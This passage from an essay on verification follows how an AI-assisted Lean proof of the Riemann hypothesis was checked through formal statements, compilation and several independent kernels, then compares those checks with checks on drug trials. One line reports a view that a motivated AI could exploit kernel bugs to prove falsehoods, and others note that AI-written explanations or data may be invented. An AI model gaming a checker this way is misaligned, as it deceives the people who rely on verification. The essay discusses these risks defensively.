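Alpöge released his proof in the language of the proof assistant Lean. A simple example shows how Lean works. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and notes that their sum is 2(a + b). In Lean, the author also has to define "even" and justify turning 2a + 2b into 2(a + b). The justification is a theorem in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain, and that theorem is itself proved from the axioms. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

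Readers don't have to trust the author or know how the proof was written, but they do have to trust the formal statement, the kernel and the axioms. If someone had defined "even" to include every number, the theorem would be correct but worthless. Lean's developers say on their website that the kernel guarantees "absolute correctness", but Aaronson notes that bugs in the kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. An author could also add the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean's three standard axioms are the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, and two that concern when statements or objects count as equal.

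Lean removes part of the dependence on colleagues that Hardwig thought unavoidable. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that what mathematicians love most about it is that it lets them work with people they have never met.

### Seventeen million lines

Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August 2026 Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that, a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

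Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used in a proof). The note's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November.

The argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, number systems with finitely many elements. The method uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, just as (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times over at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude's idea was to imitate this with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote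 (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to publish. He later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

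Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, and people commented on the timing. Alpöge said the cynical explanation was false. In most of science, an author's financial interest is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, as with Miller's imagined tobacco companies. That interest matters much less here, because people with no stake in Anthropic can run the same checks and get the same answer.

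### Four checks in a day

Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), but they checked this one in about a day. In a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean (Avigad, *The Future of Mathematics*, 2026), endorsed the statement.

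The statement answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the questions, which Buzzard wanted people to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof: does the formal statement mean what mathematicians intend, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a kernel bug?

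People have to check the statement by reading it. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote the definition to suit Claude's argument.

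There is also indirect evidence that the definition is right. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function could not make it meaningless.

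The code compiled without errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same export, a 62-gigabyte file that contains the bare proof. Without their checks, his use of Claude Code would be a weakness.

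Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing. An author could redefine a term, add an axiom or leave a gap marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry" somewhere in 17 million lines. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code, and the statements matched exactly. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

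The remaining risk was a bug in the kernel. Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that here. The best protection is to use several kernels written by different people, because a false proof would then have to exploit a weakness in each. Lean's own kernel and lean4lean accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise lean4lean's step limit for five. Nanoda, a kernel written in another programming language, accepted the full export, as did con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The export contains no program that could interfere with a checker.

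These kernels are much closer to independent checks than three reviewers who all consult the same chatbot. But the kernels all checked the same formal statement, so none could have caught a mistake in it, which is why the human reading and Robin's inequality matter.

Past results also support confidence in the proof. When Aaronson wrote, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof but none that had one. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

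Checking the proof also took far less effort than writing it. The fastest kernel, con-leche, checked in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer what Alpöge and Claude had taken about six weeks to write. For arXiv's moderators, checking a paper takes more effort than writing one.

Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Theorems that assumed only these two results no longer depend on an unproved hypothesis, but those that assume it for wider families of functions still do.

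### Why the theorem is true

A published proof usually gives mathematicians certainty that a result is true and an understanding of why, and its author gets recognition for both. In this case, certainty came long before understanding and recognition. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A proof that people understand establishes a theorem and also gives them methods for other problems. Alpöge and Claude, for example, started their proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the idea behind Stepanov's proof of a different theorem. Mathematicians can't reuse the new ideas in this proof unless someone can extract them from the 17 million lines of code.

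The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The best digested is a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down in finite time. Next is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction; its general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last, and Tao expects digesting it to take some time, though he thinks it helps that mathematicians can ask a human author questions.

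Tao had already argued in a lecture that year that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digestion. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof", a process Tao calls canonicalisation. This is close to the opposite of what Nissen and colleagues call canonisation, after which people stop going back to the evidence.

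In September, Tao (2026) had also warned that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem. Solving it would hardly change weather forecasting, so much of its value lies in the mathematics people develop while trying to solve it. They have less reason to try once a machine has produced an unreadable answer.

In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes proofs as having been a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. Since machines can now produce proofs without that understanding, he wants universities to reward new and compelling explanations as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. This seems sensible, but judging whose explanation is best is much harder than seeing who proved a theorem first.

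The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Alpöge has not yet produced a proof by that standard. They point out that mathematicians accept human proofs even though these are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, which is good evidence that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. But this is a disagreement about the word "proof", and the Riemann hypothesis is true under either definition. A number theorist who needs the hypothesis as a premise can rely on it without understanding Alpöge's argument, just as the neurologist in a migraine trial relies on the statistician.

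The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof from earlier in the autumn that human experts have already made sense of. The proof shows, in Aaronson's summary, that no zero other than −2, −4 and so on has a real part more than 3/8 away from 1/2. This limits the error in the count of primes to roughly n^(7/8), compared with roughly n^(1/2) under the full hypothesis.

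Aaronson expects the full proof to take years to digest. Alpöge thinks people will simplify it massively, and he plans to write it up properly. The number theorist Jack Thorne has already given an explanatory talk at Cambridge, which almost overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### A million dollars and a two-year wait

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) allow an award only if a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted the solution. The institute alone decides whether that has happened, and it does not explain its decisions to those whose work it evaluates.

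Alpöge has not yet written a paper for a journal to publish. Even if one appeared this month, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the path to the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that it had written the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their principles, which concern correctness and the "broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

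The two-year wait used to give experts time to find mistakes, which is mostly unnecessary here because Lean has checked the proof. The wait still gives people time to work out what the new ideas are and who deserves credit for them, which may be harder than usual because Claude supplied so many. Mathematicians can use the theorem without waiting for the institute, so the prize has little effect on whether the claim becomes settled.

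### A human draft and 377 more results

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI and had not planned to release it for another year. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours after posting it that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of various AI models. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo considers the draft far from ready.

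Masullo's approach might still work despite these problems. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, also had a serious gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor the following year. The draft has an advantage over Alpöge's code because an expert can point to the step that fails and think about how to fix it. But the reliability of a readable proof depends on the people who read it, and they need a long time to get through nearly a thousand pages of difficult mathematics. AI models sped up the reading considerably.

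In October, before either proof appeared, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. Most came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude repeatedly. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs OpenAI had supplied and checked that they were internally consistent, but he says he understood none of them. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet tested many of the results for kernel bugs or confirmed that they prove the intended theorems.

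Software can do those tests, but it is much less clear who will work through the results. If a specialist took three months to understand and rewrite each one, the October release alone would require 94 years of work. Some of the results probably aren't worth three months, but a specialist has to read enough of each to decide that.

AI can also write explanations, but they may not describe the proof that the kernel checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the theorem is proved, but anyone who studies the written version may learn an argument that contains mistakes. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

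On 23 November, within days of the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A day later, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps.

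Mathematicians disagree about how welcome this is. In October Avigad found the responses on mathematics blogs generally positive, even though everyone expected their daily work to change. De Toffoli and Duede write that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy. In an earlier essay in *After Math* (2026), they asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go.

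### Why a kernel cannot check a drug trial

A kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics the premises are axioms and earlier theorems, but in a migraine trial they include statements such as "patient 14 had five migraine days in March". Lean could verify that the average over all patients is 5.36 days and that a statistical formula then gives a certain p-value, but it could not verify that the patients existed.

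Even with honest data, the conclusion of a trial goes beyond what the kernel could prove. Doctors infer from the results of 200 patients that the drug will help people who were not in the trial. The data make this more or less probable but don't guarantee it. Someone could express the uncertainty in the formal statement by adding assumptions about how the researchers chose the patients. The kernel could then check what follows from those assumptions, but people would still have to find out whether the assumptions are true.

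Parts of the procedure that worked for the Riemann proof do have counterparts in empirical research, though each leaves something open.

| Check on the Riemann proof | Nearest counterpart for a drug trial | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Others had written the statement before the proof existed | The researchers register their question and method in advance | They may have seen the data first |
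| Anyone can compile the code | Anyone can rerun the analysis code on shared data | Somebody may have invented the data |
| Tools compare the theorem with the statement | A reader compares the analysis with the registered plan | The plan may measure the wrong thing |
| Several kernels check the same proof | Several teams analyse the same data in their own ways | All of them depend on the same data |

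Rerunning code on shared data is the easiest of these to automate. An AI agent could do it for every submission to a journal and compare the output with the numbers in the paper. This would catch copying errors, results that an AI system invented while writing, and analyses that differ from their description in the text. It would be less effective against forgers, because an LLM can help them invent a complete dataset.

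Checking whether the patients existed requires evidence from outside the paper, such as hospital records. Drug regulators already inspect some trial sites for this. Inspections are slow and expensive, but checking even a small share of trials would threaten a business that invents many. If inspectors picked 5% of trials at random, a paper mill with 20 invented trials would have a 64% chance of having at least one inspected (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who invented a single trial would have a 95% chance of escaping inspection, and might be caught only when another team gave the drug to new patients.
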